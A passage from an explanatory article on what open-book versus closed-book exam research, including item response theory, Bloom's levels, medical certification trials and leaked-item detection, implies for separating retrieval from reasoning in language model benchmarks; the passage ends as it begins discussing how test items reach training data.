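# What open-book exam research teaches about separating retrieval from reasoning in model evaluations

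## What is an open-book exam, and what is the book for a language model?

Candidates in an open-book exam may consult books, notes or the internet, while those in a closed-book exam may use only what they remember. Education researchers have compared the two for decades, partly to find out whether a good mark reflects thinking or memory. People who test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a similar problem. A model may answer a test question correctly because it worked out the answer or because the answer appeared in the text it was trained on.

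Take a class that has just studied radiocarbon dating. Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, and after death the proportion of it in their remains halves every 5,730 years. An examiner could build three questions on that fact:

1. What is the half-life of carbon-14?
2. The proportion of carbon-14 in a bone is a quarter of that in living bone. How old is the bone?
3. A laboratory tests a sample from a wooden spear and finds a quarter of the proportion in living wood. It then learns that half the carbon in the sample came from a varnish made from petroleum, which is so old that it holds no carbon-14. How old is the wood?

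The answer to the half-life question is in any table of half-lives. For the bone question, a quarter is half of a half, so two half-lives have passed and the bone is 11,460 years old. A textbook probably has a worked example with the same steps, and perhaps the same numbers. Following that example on the spear question gives 11,460 years again, which is wrong. The wood supplied all the carbon-14 in the sample but only half the carbon, so the proportion in the wood itself is a half, and the spear is 5,730 years old. The table still helps because the solver needs the half-life, but it does not contain the spear's age.

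How much a student has to reason depends on the book, though. A laboratory manual with a chapter on samples mixed with old carbon may well include the spear problem, fully solved, and a student who has read that chapter only has to remember the solution.

### What the marks are supposed to mean

The *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from ETS, the American organisation behind the GRE, defines an item as a single question together with any accompanying material and its answer choices or scoring rules. The construct is the concept or characteristic that a test is designed to measure, according to the *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), a professional body. For the radiocarbon items, the construct might be knowledge of physical constants or the ability to reason about decay. If it is reasoning, a student who forgets the number 5,730 loses marks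 for something the examiner never meant to test. But giving students a table of constants would defeat the purpose of an exam meant to test whether they know them.

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association publishes jointly with other bodies, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. A test therefore can't be called valid in general. Three correct answers on radiocarbon may be good evidence that a student learned last week's lesson but poor evidence that the student could run a dating laboratory.

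Two exams can both be called "open-book" and measure different things. In *Comparing open-book and closed-book exams in international literature in English assessments*, Walland (2025) found that researchers use the term for anything from a permitted textbook to free use of the internet. Walland studied a Cambridge literature exam for 16-year-olds that has an open-book and a closed-book version. Students taking the open-book version have a clean copy of the play, but the essay questions and marking criteria are the same. The exam board intends both versions to measure the same construct, and they probably do, unless markers reward long word-for-word quotations. The closed-book version would then also test memorisation. What an exam measures changes more when examiners write different questions because candidates have the text.

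### Ability and difficulty

The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is the share of candidates who get it right. That share depends on the candidates and the exam conditions as well as the item. For example, a class that never learned the figure would find the half-life question hard without a table and trivial with one.

The Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960, puts candidates and items on one scale. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the candidate's ability minus the item's difficulty:

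P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability and difficulty are equal, the probability of success is 50%. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which applies the model to a physics test, treats this as true by definition. Both are measured in logits, or log-odds, so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7. To use invented numbers for the radiocarbon items, suppose a student has ability 1, the bone question has difficulty 0, and the spear question has difficulty 3. The gap between ability and difficulty is 1 for the bone question, which gives the student a 73% chance of success, and −2 for the spear question, which gives a 12% chance.

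Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters in the formula, so an open book can raise a score by making questions easier. If a table lowers the difficulty of the half-life question from 0 to −3 and leaves the other two unchanged, the student's chance of answering it correctly rises from 73% to 98%, and the total score then depends more on the bone and spear questions. But if a book made every question easier by the same amount, the answers would look exactly as if every student's ability had risen by that amount. We could not tell from the open-book scores alone which had happened.

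Discrimination is how well an item separates stronger students from weaker ones. The Rasch model assumes it is the same for every item. The two-parameter model lets it vary by multiplying the gap between ability and difficulty by a number specific to each item. With a discrimination of 2, a student one unit below the item's difficulty has a 12% chance of answering correctly and a student one unit above it has an 88% chance. With a discrimination of 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, so the item separates the two students much less reliably. A book can remove an item's discrimination entirely, because once everyone can look up the half-life, everyone gets it right.

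Researchers now fit the same formulas to language models, treating each model as a candidate. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses the two-parameter version to estimate ability, so correct answers to hard and easy items count differently. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the Rasch model to look for faulty items. If all the answers depend on one ability, success on any item should correlate with success on the others, so an item that breaks this pattern is worth checking.

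The assumption of a single ability is doubtful. Two models with similar overall scores may be good at different groups of questions, so *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term to the Rasch formula for how well each model suits each item. Prior exposure would cause a similar mismatch. A model that has already seen the spear problem will probably get it right whatever its ability, and the plain Rasch formula has no term for that.

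### Bloom's levels

Difficulty is one way to sort items. Another is the kind of thinking they demand, and here most exam researchers use the taxonomy that Benjamin Bloom, an examiner at the University of Chicago, and a group of colleagues published in 1956 so that universities could share questions. A second group revised it in 2001. Krathwohl, in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002), who worked on both versions, gives the current six levels:

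- **Remember:** retrieve knowledge from long-term memory.
- **Understand:** work out what a text, a speech or a diagram means.
- **Apply:** carry out a procedure in a given situation.
- **Analyse:** break material into parts and find how they relate.
- **Evaluate:** judge by criteria and standards.
- **Create:** put elements together into something new.

The half-life question is plainly "remember" and the bone question "apply". The spear question is probably "analyse" under Krathwohl's definitions, because the solver has to split the sample into wood and varnish. But *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains*, a study of an open-book medical exam, counted any use of knowledge on new problems or in new contexts as "apply", which would include the spear question. Raters also disagree when they share a definition. In *Using Assessments to Investigate and Compare the Nature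 of Learning*, which classified questions from introductory science courses at one American university, raters working independently agreed on 83% of the biology items and 76% of the physics items before discussing the rest.

There is only weak evidence for the view of Bloom's group that a student had to master each level before the next. *Probing Internal Assumptions of the Revised Bloom's Taxonomy* reviews the older studies, in which one underlying factor predicted performance at all six levels, some levels were directly linked to non-adjacent levels, and the top two were in the wrong order. The 2001 revision swapped those two and allowed the levels to overlap. For example, explaining something, which counts as "understand", can be more complex than executing a routine procedure, which counts as "apply".

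Higher-level questions are not always harder, though teachers often assume they are. *Using Assessments to Investigate and Compare the Nature of Learning* compared each multiple-choice item's level with the share of students who answered it correctly. The rank correlation was −0.018 across about 900 biology items, which is effectively zero, and −0.169 across about 280 physics items, a slight tendency for higher-level items to be harder. Hardly any of the items went beyond "apply" or "analyse", so the study could have missed a stronger pattern at the highest levels. *Development and Test-Item Analysis of a Freely Available 1900-Item Question Bank* found a hint of one in questions for rheumatology trainees that covered all six levels. Evaluation items were the hardest, with about 41% correct on average, but comprehension items, at about 72%, were slightly easier than knowledge items, at about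 68%.

*Low-Stakes, Growth-Oriented Testing in Large-Enrollment General Chemistry 1* reports a Rasch analysis of a chemistry course in which item difficulty did follow the levels of Marzano's taxonomy, a rival to Bloom's that runs from retrieval through comprehension and analysis to using knowledge. So the questions within one course can get harder as the taxonomy's levels rise. In general, though, Bloom's levels describe what an item demands and poorly predict how many people will get it right, since nearly everyone can miss a question that only asks them to recall an obscure definition.

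### What a model has with it in the exam

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first train it on text from websites, books and computer code, adjusting the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). They then train it further, for example on human ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a program can check. After that the weights normally stay fixed. The model can produce many facts from its weights, and some passages word for word, although the weights don't contain documents that anyone could open and search. Researchers call what a model can produce from its weights alone its parametric knowledge.

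Evaluators usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of items with known answers. Software places each item in the prompt (the text that the model receives), compares the model's final answer with the known one, and reports the share of correct answers. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) object that developers routinely present these scores as measures of reasoning, when the scores record only how many answers were right.

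A model can draw on up to three sources during a test. It always has its weights. The evaluator may put documents in the prompt, such as a table of half-lives or a textbook chapter, much as the Cambridge exam gives every student a clean copy of the play. The evaluator may also let the model use a search engine, as in an exam with free use of the internet.

A test with no documents and no search is usually defined as closed-book, and the model's weights correspond to the student's memory. The comparison is fair up to a point, since students also bring what they have learned to a closed-book exam. But their examiner knows roughly what the course covered and can set a question outside it. An evaluator seldom has a full list of what a model was trained on, and it is hard to find out whether the test itself was included. The weights also cover far more material than any student's memory, including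 laboratory manuals.

A model's weights also don't behave quite like a book. A reader with the page open can use a sentence to answer questions in either direction. Nwadike and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Berglund and others, the "reversal curse", in which a model answers correctly when a question runs one way but fails when it runs the other, even though the fact was in its training text.

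For evaluation, the most important difference between weights, documents and search is that an examiner cannot take away the weights. An exam board can set the same paper with and without the book to measure how much the book helped, and an evaluator can do the same with documents or search. But the weights hold both the model's knowledge and its skill, so removing them would leave no model to test. Methods for making a model "unlearn" chosen material often suppress an answer without erasing it, and a little further training can bring it back. An evaluator can therefore measure weights alone, weights plus documents, or weights plus search, but never documents alone. If a model has a table of half-lives in its prompt and answers 5,730 years for carbon-14, that single answer does not show whether it used the table or recalled the figure from training.

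### Retrieval and reasoning

From here on, retrieval means getting an answer, or a fact needed to reach it, from memory, a document or the web. Reasoning means combining facts and rules in steps to derive an answer that the candidate did not retrieve.

The two are hard to separate in practice. Reasoning needs facts, so a student who works out why the varnish matters but remembers the half-life as 7,530 years gets the spear question wrong, and scores the same zero as a student who never noticed the varnish. A test can also credit reasoning that never took place, because people and models can remember methods as well as facts. *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam*, which sorted statistics questions by Bloom's levels, classed repeating a previously seen example as knowledge, alongside recalling a formula. *Probing Internal Assumptions of the Revised Bloom's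 Taxonomy* gives the case of a teacher who hands out a study guide listing the accepted analyses of a graph. An exam question about that graph then drops from "analyse" to "remember", although its wording is unchanged. Under AERA's *Standards*, anyone who says a test measures mathematical reasoning should check that candidates do reason about the material, and do not just follow a standard procedure that happens to fit those items.

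Whether an item calls for reasoning therefore depends on both the item and the candidate's history. Nwadike and colleagues build this into a three-category scheme for language models.

Memorisation is the near-exact reproduction of a sequence of tokens the model has seen before, and it tends to fail when the wording changes. In one example from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, the candidate must name the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and someone who has never met the term cannot work it out by reasoning.

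They use "comprehension" to mean learned associations that survive rewording but involve no step-by-step search. One benchmark item says Sammy wanted to go "where the people were" and offers "populated areas" among the options. A model can answer it from the link between "people" and "populated" alone. This definition is much narrower than Bloom's "understand", and it leaves open the separate dispute over whether models understand anything.

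Reasoning is a search in which the model starts from the concepts in the question and moves through intermediate ones until it reaches an answer. What it finds at each step determines what it tries next and when it stops. Formally, a function f_t produces each state s_t from the previous one, and the search stops at the first state that meets a condition set by the input. A fixed three-step procedure does not count as reasoning, even if it gives a good result. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so on this view it can carry out an open-ended search only by writing out intermediate steps and building on them.

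That definition is stricter than the working one above. A student who applies the two-half-lives recipe to a bone for the first time derives the answer in steps, which counts as reasoning under the working definition but hardly involves a search. The stricter definition does capture how practice changes a task. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen 3 school mathematics problems of one type with a model that has seen 10,000. The first model may still need to reason through the next problem, while the second can complete a familiar pattern.

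They go too far when they write that memorisation or association alone could not answer an item about the flaw in an argument for preschool education. A model that had seen the item and its key in training could answer it from memory, and they accept as much later in the guide, where they describe how leaked test items reduce an evaluation to memorisation. They propose examining the written steps along with the final answer, by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes too. This can show whether a model relies on its steps, but not where the steps came from. A model reciting the laboratory manual's solution to the spear problem, for example, would also write good steps.

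## What changes when people may look things up in an exam?

Decades of research have not settled whether open-book or closed-book exams work better. Durning, Dong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations*, searched four databases for studies up to June 2013 and kept 37 of the 4,192 they found. Candidates seemed to take longer on open-book exams and may have prepared more for closed-book ones. Marks tended to be higher in closed-book exams, particularly where candidates had prepared more for them. The reviewers did not think the evidence justified relying on either format alone.

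Higher marks without the book are surprising, since students who have one can ignore it. A possible explanation is that these comparisons often change several things at once. Students who expect a book may revise less, and examiners who expect one may write harder questions. Another meta-analysis, by Larwin and others, found that books and notes raised marks, especially notes that students had made themselves. Both reviews included individual studies whose results went against the overall finding.

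Of the 37 studies Durning reviewed, 30 looked at marks and only five at psychometrics or logistics, the category that would cover item difficulty and discrimination. The older research therefore gives little evidence on whether a mark still means the same thing when candidates can use a book. Several larger studies have since examined this.

### Which questions get easier

In 2020 the pandemic forced Imperial College London to move an end-of-year exam for second-year medical students online, after staff had already written it as a closed-book exam. In *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains*, researchers there compare it with the 2019 exam. The 320 students in 2019 answered from memory, while the 337 in 2020 could freely use the internet, journals and their notes. Each exam had 128 multiple-choice questions, with about a minute for each. Two of the researchers sorted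 the questions into a "remember" group and a combined "understand/apply" group. They found none at the higher levels of Bloom's taxonomy.

| Kind of question | Correct, closed-book (2019) | Correct, open-book (2020) | Odds, closed-book | Odds, open-book | Odds rose by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 73.0% | 88.7% | 2.70 | 7.85 | 2.9 |
| Understand/apply | 70.4% | 84.4% | 2.38 | 5.41 | 2.3 |

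The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so 73.0% correct gives 73.0 / 27.0, or 2.70. Odds suit this comparison better than percentage points because a question that 95% of students already get right cannot gain more than five points. Dividing the factor for "remember" questions by the other factor gives 1.28 (before rounding), which is the extra benefit for "remember" questions, and the researchers' regression gives the same figure. The share of right answers on "remember" questions rose by about a fifth, so an odds ratio of 2.9 does not mean 2.9 times as many right answers.

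Both kinds of question became much easier. The researchers suggest that students could find answers to some of the "understand" and "apply" questions online. They also think some students miss such questions in a closed-book exam only because they have forgotten a fact, like a student who misremembers the half-life of carbon-14 as 7,530 years. This makes it hard to measure retrieval by subtracting a closed-book mark from an open-book mark, because the difference mixes answers that students found ready-made with answers they worked out after finding one missing fact.

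The extra benefit for recall is less certain than the 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.37 for the 1.28 suggests, because the researchers' regression treats about 84,000 individual answers as independent. The two exams had only 16 questions in common, so some of the difference could come from which questions each included. If we count each question as one observation and use the reported spread of scores, the "remember" questions gained 1.7 percentage points more than the others, with a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The medians show a wider gap, with a gain of 18 points for "remember" questions and 10 for the others. The students also came from different year groups, and nobody supervised the 2020 exam. Imperial shuffled the questions for each student to make collusion harder, but the researchers can't rule out cheating.

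*Closed or Open Book for Invigilated Tests* (Hickson, 2021) avoids two of these problems because the exams were supervised and the questions were identical. Hickson taught a first-year macroeconomics course in New Zealand and reused 46 multiple-choice questions that students could not access beforehand. One class of 340 had answered them closed-book, and a class of 248 answered them open-book in 2020. The average score rose slightly, from 72.9% to 74.0%. Scores on "remember" questions rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, while scores on "understand" questions fell from 72.1% to 68.4%. Scores on the nine "apply" questions stayed at about 70%.

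Hickson suspects that the open-book class revised less, then found that notes are little help with material they had never understood. The 2020 class may also have been slightly weaker. If it was four points weaker on everything, and the notes helped only with recall, the scores would look much the same. Either way, "remember" questions gained almost ten points relative to "understand" questions. Because both classes answered the same questions, this is better evidence than Imperial's that a book helps most with recall.

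However, the average gain at a Bloom level is only a rough guide to how a book will change scores on a particular question. One "remember" question, about the purpose of the economic reforms of the 1980s and early 1990s, rose from 29% correct to 69%, which accounts for roughly a third of the average gain at that level. Another, about what holds back economic growth, fell from 82% to 74%.

Imperial also gave its final-year students open-book exams with internet access in 2020. Sam, Reid and Amin (2020), in *High‐stakes, remote‐access, open‐book examinations*, report that the median mark was identical to that of the previous three years' closed-book exams, and that discrimination was similar. In the school's other open-book exam that year, the average mark rose by about 14 points. Sam and colleagues attribute their result to the questions, which came from a national bank and tested clinical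 reasoning and decisions. But final-year students also know more medicine than second-years and probably have less to look up.

### Who gains, and how much time they have

All the comparisons so far involve different year groups, but *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics* (Lipner, Brossman and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial. The researchers worked with the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), whose certified physicians take an exam to keep their certificates. They randomly assigned 825 physicians to answer the same questions with or without UpToDate, an online medical reference, and with either the usual time or 15 minutes more.

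Average discrimination was slightly higher in the open-book groups (0.39) than in the closed-book groups (0.34). If these figures are read as slopes in the two-parameter formula from the previous section, a physician one unit above an item's difficulty is more likely to answer correctly than a physician one unit below it, by 17 percentage points in the closed-book exam and 19 in the open-book exam. Even this small rise is notable, because UpToDate could have narrowed the gap between physicians, as a table of half-lives would.

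Kuehn (2017), reporting for the medical news site Medscape on a trial of an open-book exam for physicians, writes that stronger physicians gained more from the format than weaker ones. That makes sense if physicians need some knowledge to use a reference well. A physician who has narrowed a case down to two diagnoses can look up the one finding that separates them, while one with no idea has to read about a dozen diseases.

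Hickson found a related pattern among the economics students. On "understand" questions, the C students in the open-book class scored nearly 9 points lower than those in the closed-book class, while the A students did equally well in both. Weaker students may have cut their revision more than stronger students did, so the gap could reflect preparation as well as what happened in the exam.

Looking things up also takes time. The physicians in Lipner's trial spent 79 seconds per question without UpToDate and 110 seconds with it. They opened it for 45% of the questions, according to I.M. Matters' *‘Open-book’ format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017). If the other questions took no longer than they did without UpToDate, each look-up added about 70 seconds. Only 54% of the physicians surveyed said they had enough time to look things up. Remembering the answer therefore still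 helps in an open-book exam, because it leaves more time for other questions.

Time pressure was worse in a real certification exam. *Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References* (2018) covers 546 physicians who took an exam to stay certified in a medical subspecialty, some with reference material and some without. Those with references averaged 534 points, compared with 473 for those without, after adjusting for how well they had done when they first qualified. But those with references were about 13 times as likely to finish a section with less than a minute left. Some probably rushed questions they could have answered, so their scores would partly reflect how fast they searched. The researchers did not assign physicians to the two groups at random, so the 61-point advantage may not be due entirely to the references.

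If an open-book exam allows plenty of time, badly prepared candidates could look up nearly everything. *Directing students to profound open-book test preparation* (2010), a paper by University of Groningen researchers, raises this possibility and suggests shortening open-book tests so that students have to prepare. Its own evidence is thin. Second-year medical students who reported deeper study finished the open-book questions slightly sooner, with a correlation of −0.14, but third-years showed no such relationship.

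Lipner's trial added only 15 minutes, so it doesn't show how generous extra time would affect results. The physicians were volunteers, and the exam did not count towards their certificates. ABIM employed three of the four researchers, and it had announced before publication that it would allow an electronic resource in some of its exams. *Physician Driven Change* (Lipner, 2018) confirms that it added UpToDate in 2018. None of this makes the discrimination figures wrong, but they come from an organisation that had already decided to allow such a resource.

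### One ability, but a different order of difficulty

Lipner and colleagues also checked how many abilities their exam measured, using factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that the same people tend to get right. A test is called unidimensional if one underlying ability, or factor, explains most of the pattern. They found one strong dimension and concluded that the exam measured the same thing with and without UpToDate. In ABIM (2017), the board's announcement of the results, Lipner adds that the exam did not become solely a measure of physicians' ability to look things up.

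A study of family physicians seems at first to contradict this. The American Board of Family Medicine runs a one-day closed-book exam that allows about 1.3 minutes per question. Since 2019, certified physicians have been able to answer questions online over three or four years instead. They get five minutes per question and may use any source except other people. In *Examining the Construct Stability of the Family Medicine Certification Scale*, O'Neill, Stelter and Wang (2024) estimated the Rasch difficulty of 298 questions under both formats.

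The two sets of difficulties correlated at only 0.558. Of the 298 questions, 43% became easier in the online version, 20% became harder and 37% showed no significant change. The 37% is probably too high, because changes are harder to detect in questions with fewer answers. The board had far more data on the 106 questions that had counted towards scores in the main part of the one-day exam, and 80% of those changed, with 47% becoming easier and 33% harder.

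Two physicians on the board's staff then looked for common features among the questions whose difficulty had changed. They could look up almost all of the questions that had become easier in two or three minutes with an ordinary search engine. These questions often contained a diagnostic keyword to type in, though examiners can write questions with fewer such clues. The questions that had become harder had no single feature in common, but most described a complicated patient and took several rounds of searching, which is difficult to finish in five minutes. The physicians knew which way each question had moved when they proposed these explanations, so they are plausible guesses that nobody has yet tested on new questions.

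Extra time and internet access seem unlikely to make any question harder, so some of the 60 may not have become harder in the ordinary sense. The Rasch model estimates each question's difficulty relative to the others, and the board links its two exams through anchor questions whose difficulty it treats as fixed. If the internet makes the anchors somewhat easier, the extra right answers raise the physicians' estimated ability, and a question they answer exactly as well as before will look harder. The two groups of physicians also differed. Those who took the online version had passed the one-day exam about ten years earlier and had volunteered for the new format, and some questions may be easier or harder for experienced physicians.

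Even so, the order of difficulty clearly changed, and this is compatible with Lipner's single dominant factor. Suppose an exam asks who won a Nobel Prize for radiocarbon dating (Willard Libby, in 1960), along with the earlier question about the age of a bone. From memory, the Nobel question has a difficulty of 2 and the bone question 0. With a search engine, the Nobel question drops to −2 and the bone question stays where it was. For a student with ability 1 and another with ability −1, the Rasch formula gives these chances of success:

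| | Nobel question, closed-book | Bone question, closed-book | Nobel question, open-book | Bone question, open-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger student | 27% | 73% | 95% | 73% |
| Weaker student | 5% | 27% | 73% | 27% |

When students may look things up, the Nobel question goes from the harder of the two to the easier. The stronger student is still ahead on both questions in both formats, and one number per student still accounts for every chance in the table. Factor analysis measures whether people who do well on some questions also do well on the others, and making a question easier for everyone does not affect that. An exam can therefore keep one dominant factor even when the order of difficulty of its questions changes.

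A second factor would appear if skill at searching had little to do with medical knowledge, because some physicians who knew little medicine would do well on the searchable questions and badly on the rest. If good physicians are also good searchers, the analysis will still show one factor, but it will combine medical knowledge with skill at searching. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that the online exam measures some skill at finding information quickly and accurately.

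Lipner's finding that the exam measured a single dimension makes it unlikely that UpToDate split it into two unrelated tests, but what the exam measured could still have shifted slightly towards skill at searching. Each physician in the trial took the exam in only one format. A direct check would give the same physicians comparable questions with and without UpToDate and see whether their scores rank them in the same order.

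At Imperial, Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency (how far the answers to different questions agree), was 0.91 for the closed-book exam and 0.94 for the open-book one. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* points out that internet access could raise alpha merely because students search in similar ways and find the same pages, so high internal consistency is not conclusive either.

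The family medicine board recalibrates to account for the changed order. When a question functions differently online, the board treats it as a new question with its own difficulty. It then applies the same pass mark to both exams, so physicians who can search don't get an easier pass. A given score may still reflect a different mix of knowledge and searching in each exam.

### Does an open book make students study more deeply?

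Supporters of open-book exams often argue that students who don't have to memorise facts will spend their time understanding them. If so, the format would improve reasoning through the way students prepare. Medical students at Groningen were good subjects for testing this because their exams had a closed-book part on core knowledge and an open-book part on knowledge that a doctor may look up. Heijne-Penninga, Kuks and colleagues (2008), in *Influence of open- and closed-book tests on medical students' learning approaches*, asked 423 second-years and 306 third-years how they had prepared for each part. The questionnaire covered habits such as structuring the material and relating it to what they already knew.

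The researchers expected students to study more deeply for the open-book part, but found that they studied less deeply. One of their explanations is that students have to organise material to remember it, so memorising and understanding don't really conflict.

The difference was small, though. In Heijne-Penninga's *Open-book tests assessed* (2010), 239 second-year students averaged 77.5 for depth of study when preparing for the open-book part of their exam and 79.4 for the closed-book part, on a scale from 24 to 120. They reported studying 11.2 hours a week for the open-book part and 20.1 for the closed-book part. But the open-book part had only 30 questions and the closed-book part had 70, so students spent more time per question on the open-book material. In the final statistical model, neither depth of study nor hours predicted marks in either part.

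*Directing students to profound open-book test preparation* describes another experiment at Groningen, in which students prepared some topics for the closed-book part of a test and others for the open-book part. Each part also included a few questions on topics prepared for the other. Students did worst when they had to answer from memory on material they had prepared for the open-book part. Their performance did not suffer comparably when closed-book material appeared in the open-book part. They had evidently come to depend on having their books. But the misplaced questions were few and covered different material, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

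Expecting an open-book exam may reduce studying in other settings too. Hickson cites an experiment by Agarwal and Roediger in which students who expected an open-book test spent less time studying. In Lipner's trial, 43% of the physicians surveyed said they would spend less time preparing for an open-book exam. That seems a lot for people whose certificates depend on the result, though Kuehn writes "only 43%".

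Other studies measure what students remember afterwards. Trying to recall something strengthens the memory of it more than rereading does, which psychologists call the testing effect. An open-book test requires less recall, so it might leave weaker memories. In *Examining the testing effect with open- and closed-book tests*, Agarwal, Karpicke and colleagues (2008) gave students prose passages to learn. Students scored higher on the initial test when they had the book, but the advantage was gone on a test a week later. With feedback, both kinds of test helped students remember more than rereading did.

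Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede (2019), in *Open-Book Versus Closed-Book Tests in University Classes*, did find a difference over a longer period. They randomly divided 59 first-semester psychology students at the University of Erfurt between two parallel seminars. At the end of each of seven lessons, both groups answered the same two or three practice questions, one group with notes and handouts and the other without. A surprise closed-book quiz the following week repeated all 16 questions. The closed-book group scored 45% and the open-book group 37%. Eight weeks later, the course exam included nine new questions on the same topics, and the closed-book group scored 61% on them against 48% for the open-book group. On the 21 exam questions about other topics, the groups did not differ significantly.

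Thirteen percentage points on nine questions is a little over one question per student. One of the researchers taught both seminars and knew which group they expected to do better. The researchers also had no record of how much the students studied at home. Students who couldn't answer a practice question from memory would have been uncomfortably aware of what they didn't know, and may have reread it at home. Rummer and colleagues accept that motivation could explain part of the result. In any case, they compared practice tests, so their result is about how students learn, not what a mark in an open-book exam measures.

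Some evidence suggests that the better format for practice depends on the question. Rummer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Roelle and Berthold in which students read a text and then practised with or without it. Students who had to summarise the text benefited more from practising without it, while those who had to draw inferences benefited more from practising with it. Students need the facts to draw inferences, so those who could not recall them probably had little to practise on.

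Permzadian and Cho (2025), in *Does Test Format Affect Learning?*, combined 44 results covering 3,499 people. They measured the effect of format on learning as g, the difference between group averages in standard deviations, and got −0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.75 to 0.32. This average is too uncertain to support their conclusion that the formats are comparably effective. The interval includes a difference of three quarters of a standard deviation, which would be large in education, as well as zero and a modest effect in the other direction. The results also vary a great deal, partly depending on how long researchers waited before testing what students had learned.

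*Does the Format of an Assessment (Closed Book or Open Book)*, a literature review by the same researchers (Permzadian and Cho, 2025), found that students consistently forgot less after closed-book tests. It measured forgetting as the percentage change between a first test and a final one, but a first score with the book open does not measure memory. If one class scores 90% with the book, another scores 75% without it, and both score 60% on the final test, the first appears to have forgotten a third of the material and the second a fifth, although both now know the same amount. Some of the faster forgetting after open-book tests may just reflect that students no longer have the book.

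The claim that open-book exams produce deeper study therefore has little support. The Groningen questionnaires provide slight evidence of the opposite, and the evidence on retention is mixed. Most of this matters less for language models, which can't study less in anticipation of being allowed to search.

### What the word "open-book" leaves out

How an open-book format affects marks depends on the questions, what candidates already know and how much time they have.

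The evidence is strongest for the role of the questions. Hickson and O'Neill both compared identical questions across formats and found that some became much easier while others did not. The evidence for prior knowledge comes from the randomised trial, in which stronger physicians benefited more, although it used one reference work and one kind of exam. The role of time is the least certain. The rush in the subspecialty exam shows that time matters, but the family medicine study changed the time limit and the sources together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

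## How do exam answers get into a model's training data, and can anyone tell?

Some candidates have seen the questions on a secure exam before they take it, which testing bodies call item preknowledge. It usually begins with earlier candidates, who memorise or record questions, then sell them or share them through review courses and online groups. *Detecting Examinees With Pre-knowledge in Experimental Data* (Toton and Maynes, 2019) lists some of the larger cases. ABIM, the board in the UpToDate trial, suspended the certificates of 139 physicians for seeking or sharing exam content through preparation courses. In several countries where candidates were sharing GRE questions online, average scores rose by 50 to 100 points on sections marked from 200 to 800.

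An invigilator can't see preknowledge, so testing bodies look for signs of it in the results, such as unusual speed. *Detecting Suspect Examinees* (2017) plots scores against total time for a 40-question certification exam. The median was 43 seconds per question, or nearly half an hour in all, but a cluster of candidates scored close to 100% in under nine minutes.

An expert might also be fast, so Toton and Maynes compare each response time with those of people who gave an equally right or wrong answer without having seen the question before. They tested this on 93 undergraduates taking a GRE maths test, who were randomly assigned to study half the questions beforehand, half the questions with the right answers, or nothing. The method separated students with and without preknowledge with 97% accuracy. Conditions were close to ideal, though, because the researchers knew which students had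 seen nothing and could use them for comparison. In *Using Response Time to Detect Item Preknowledge in Computer-Based Licensure Examinations*, Qian, Staniewska and colleagues (2016) flagged 2 of 111 questions and 2 of 1,172 candidates in one real licensing exam and none in another, but nobody knows how many they missed.

Another sign is a gap between scores on old questions and new ones. Wang (2016) proposes dividing a test into rarely used and heavily exposed items and looking for candidates who do better on the exposed items than their scores on the rarely used ones would predict. This depends on the rarely used items being secure. One method that Toton and Maynes review still worked when 15% of the supposedly secure items had leaked, but not when 30% had.

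Leaks also change the statistics of exam questions. In *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?*, Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2016) simulated an 80-question exam in which 10% of candidates already knew 11 questions. The leaked questions became worse at separating strong candidates from weak ones, because some weak candidates got them right. Answers to the leaked questions were also more correlated with one another than ability could explain, because the same candidates had seen them all. A method that combined these signs with changes in difficulty flagged all the leaked questions, along with 5% of the others.

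Test-takers can lose their results over such evidence. The programme that runs the US medical licensing exam, USMLE, found anomalous results associated with Nepal, invalidated a group of scores and told the candidates to take a new exam. Two Nepali doctors sued for discrimination. A federal judge dismissed the case because they had waived their claims and had also failed to state a valid one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025). The dismissal therefore does not show whether the statistics were right.

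Response times reveal little about a model, which does the same amount of computation for each token whether or not it has seen the question. Comparing its scores on old and new questions works better. But testing bodies know what a normal result looks like because most of their candidates are honest. Evaluators mostly lack that baseline, since large models learn from many of the same web pages and a leaked benchmark may have reached all of them.

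### Copies, duplicates and practice

A model can meet a test question in training in three ways. Take the spear problem from the first section. An exact copy is the same text on some web page. A semantic duplicate asks the same thing in other words, for example about a wooden bow whose carbon comes half from tar. The third way is to train on other examples of the same task, such as a thousand problems about samples mixed with old carbon, none of them equivalent to the spear problem. (A model with a search engine can also find answers during the test, but that is a separate problem.)

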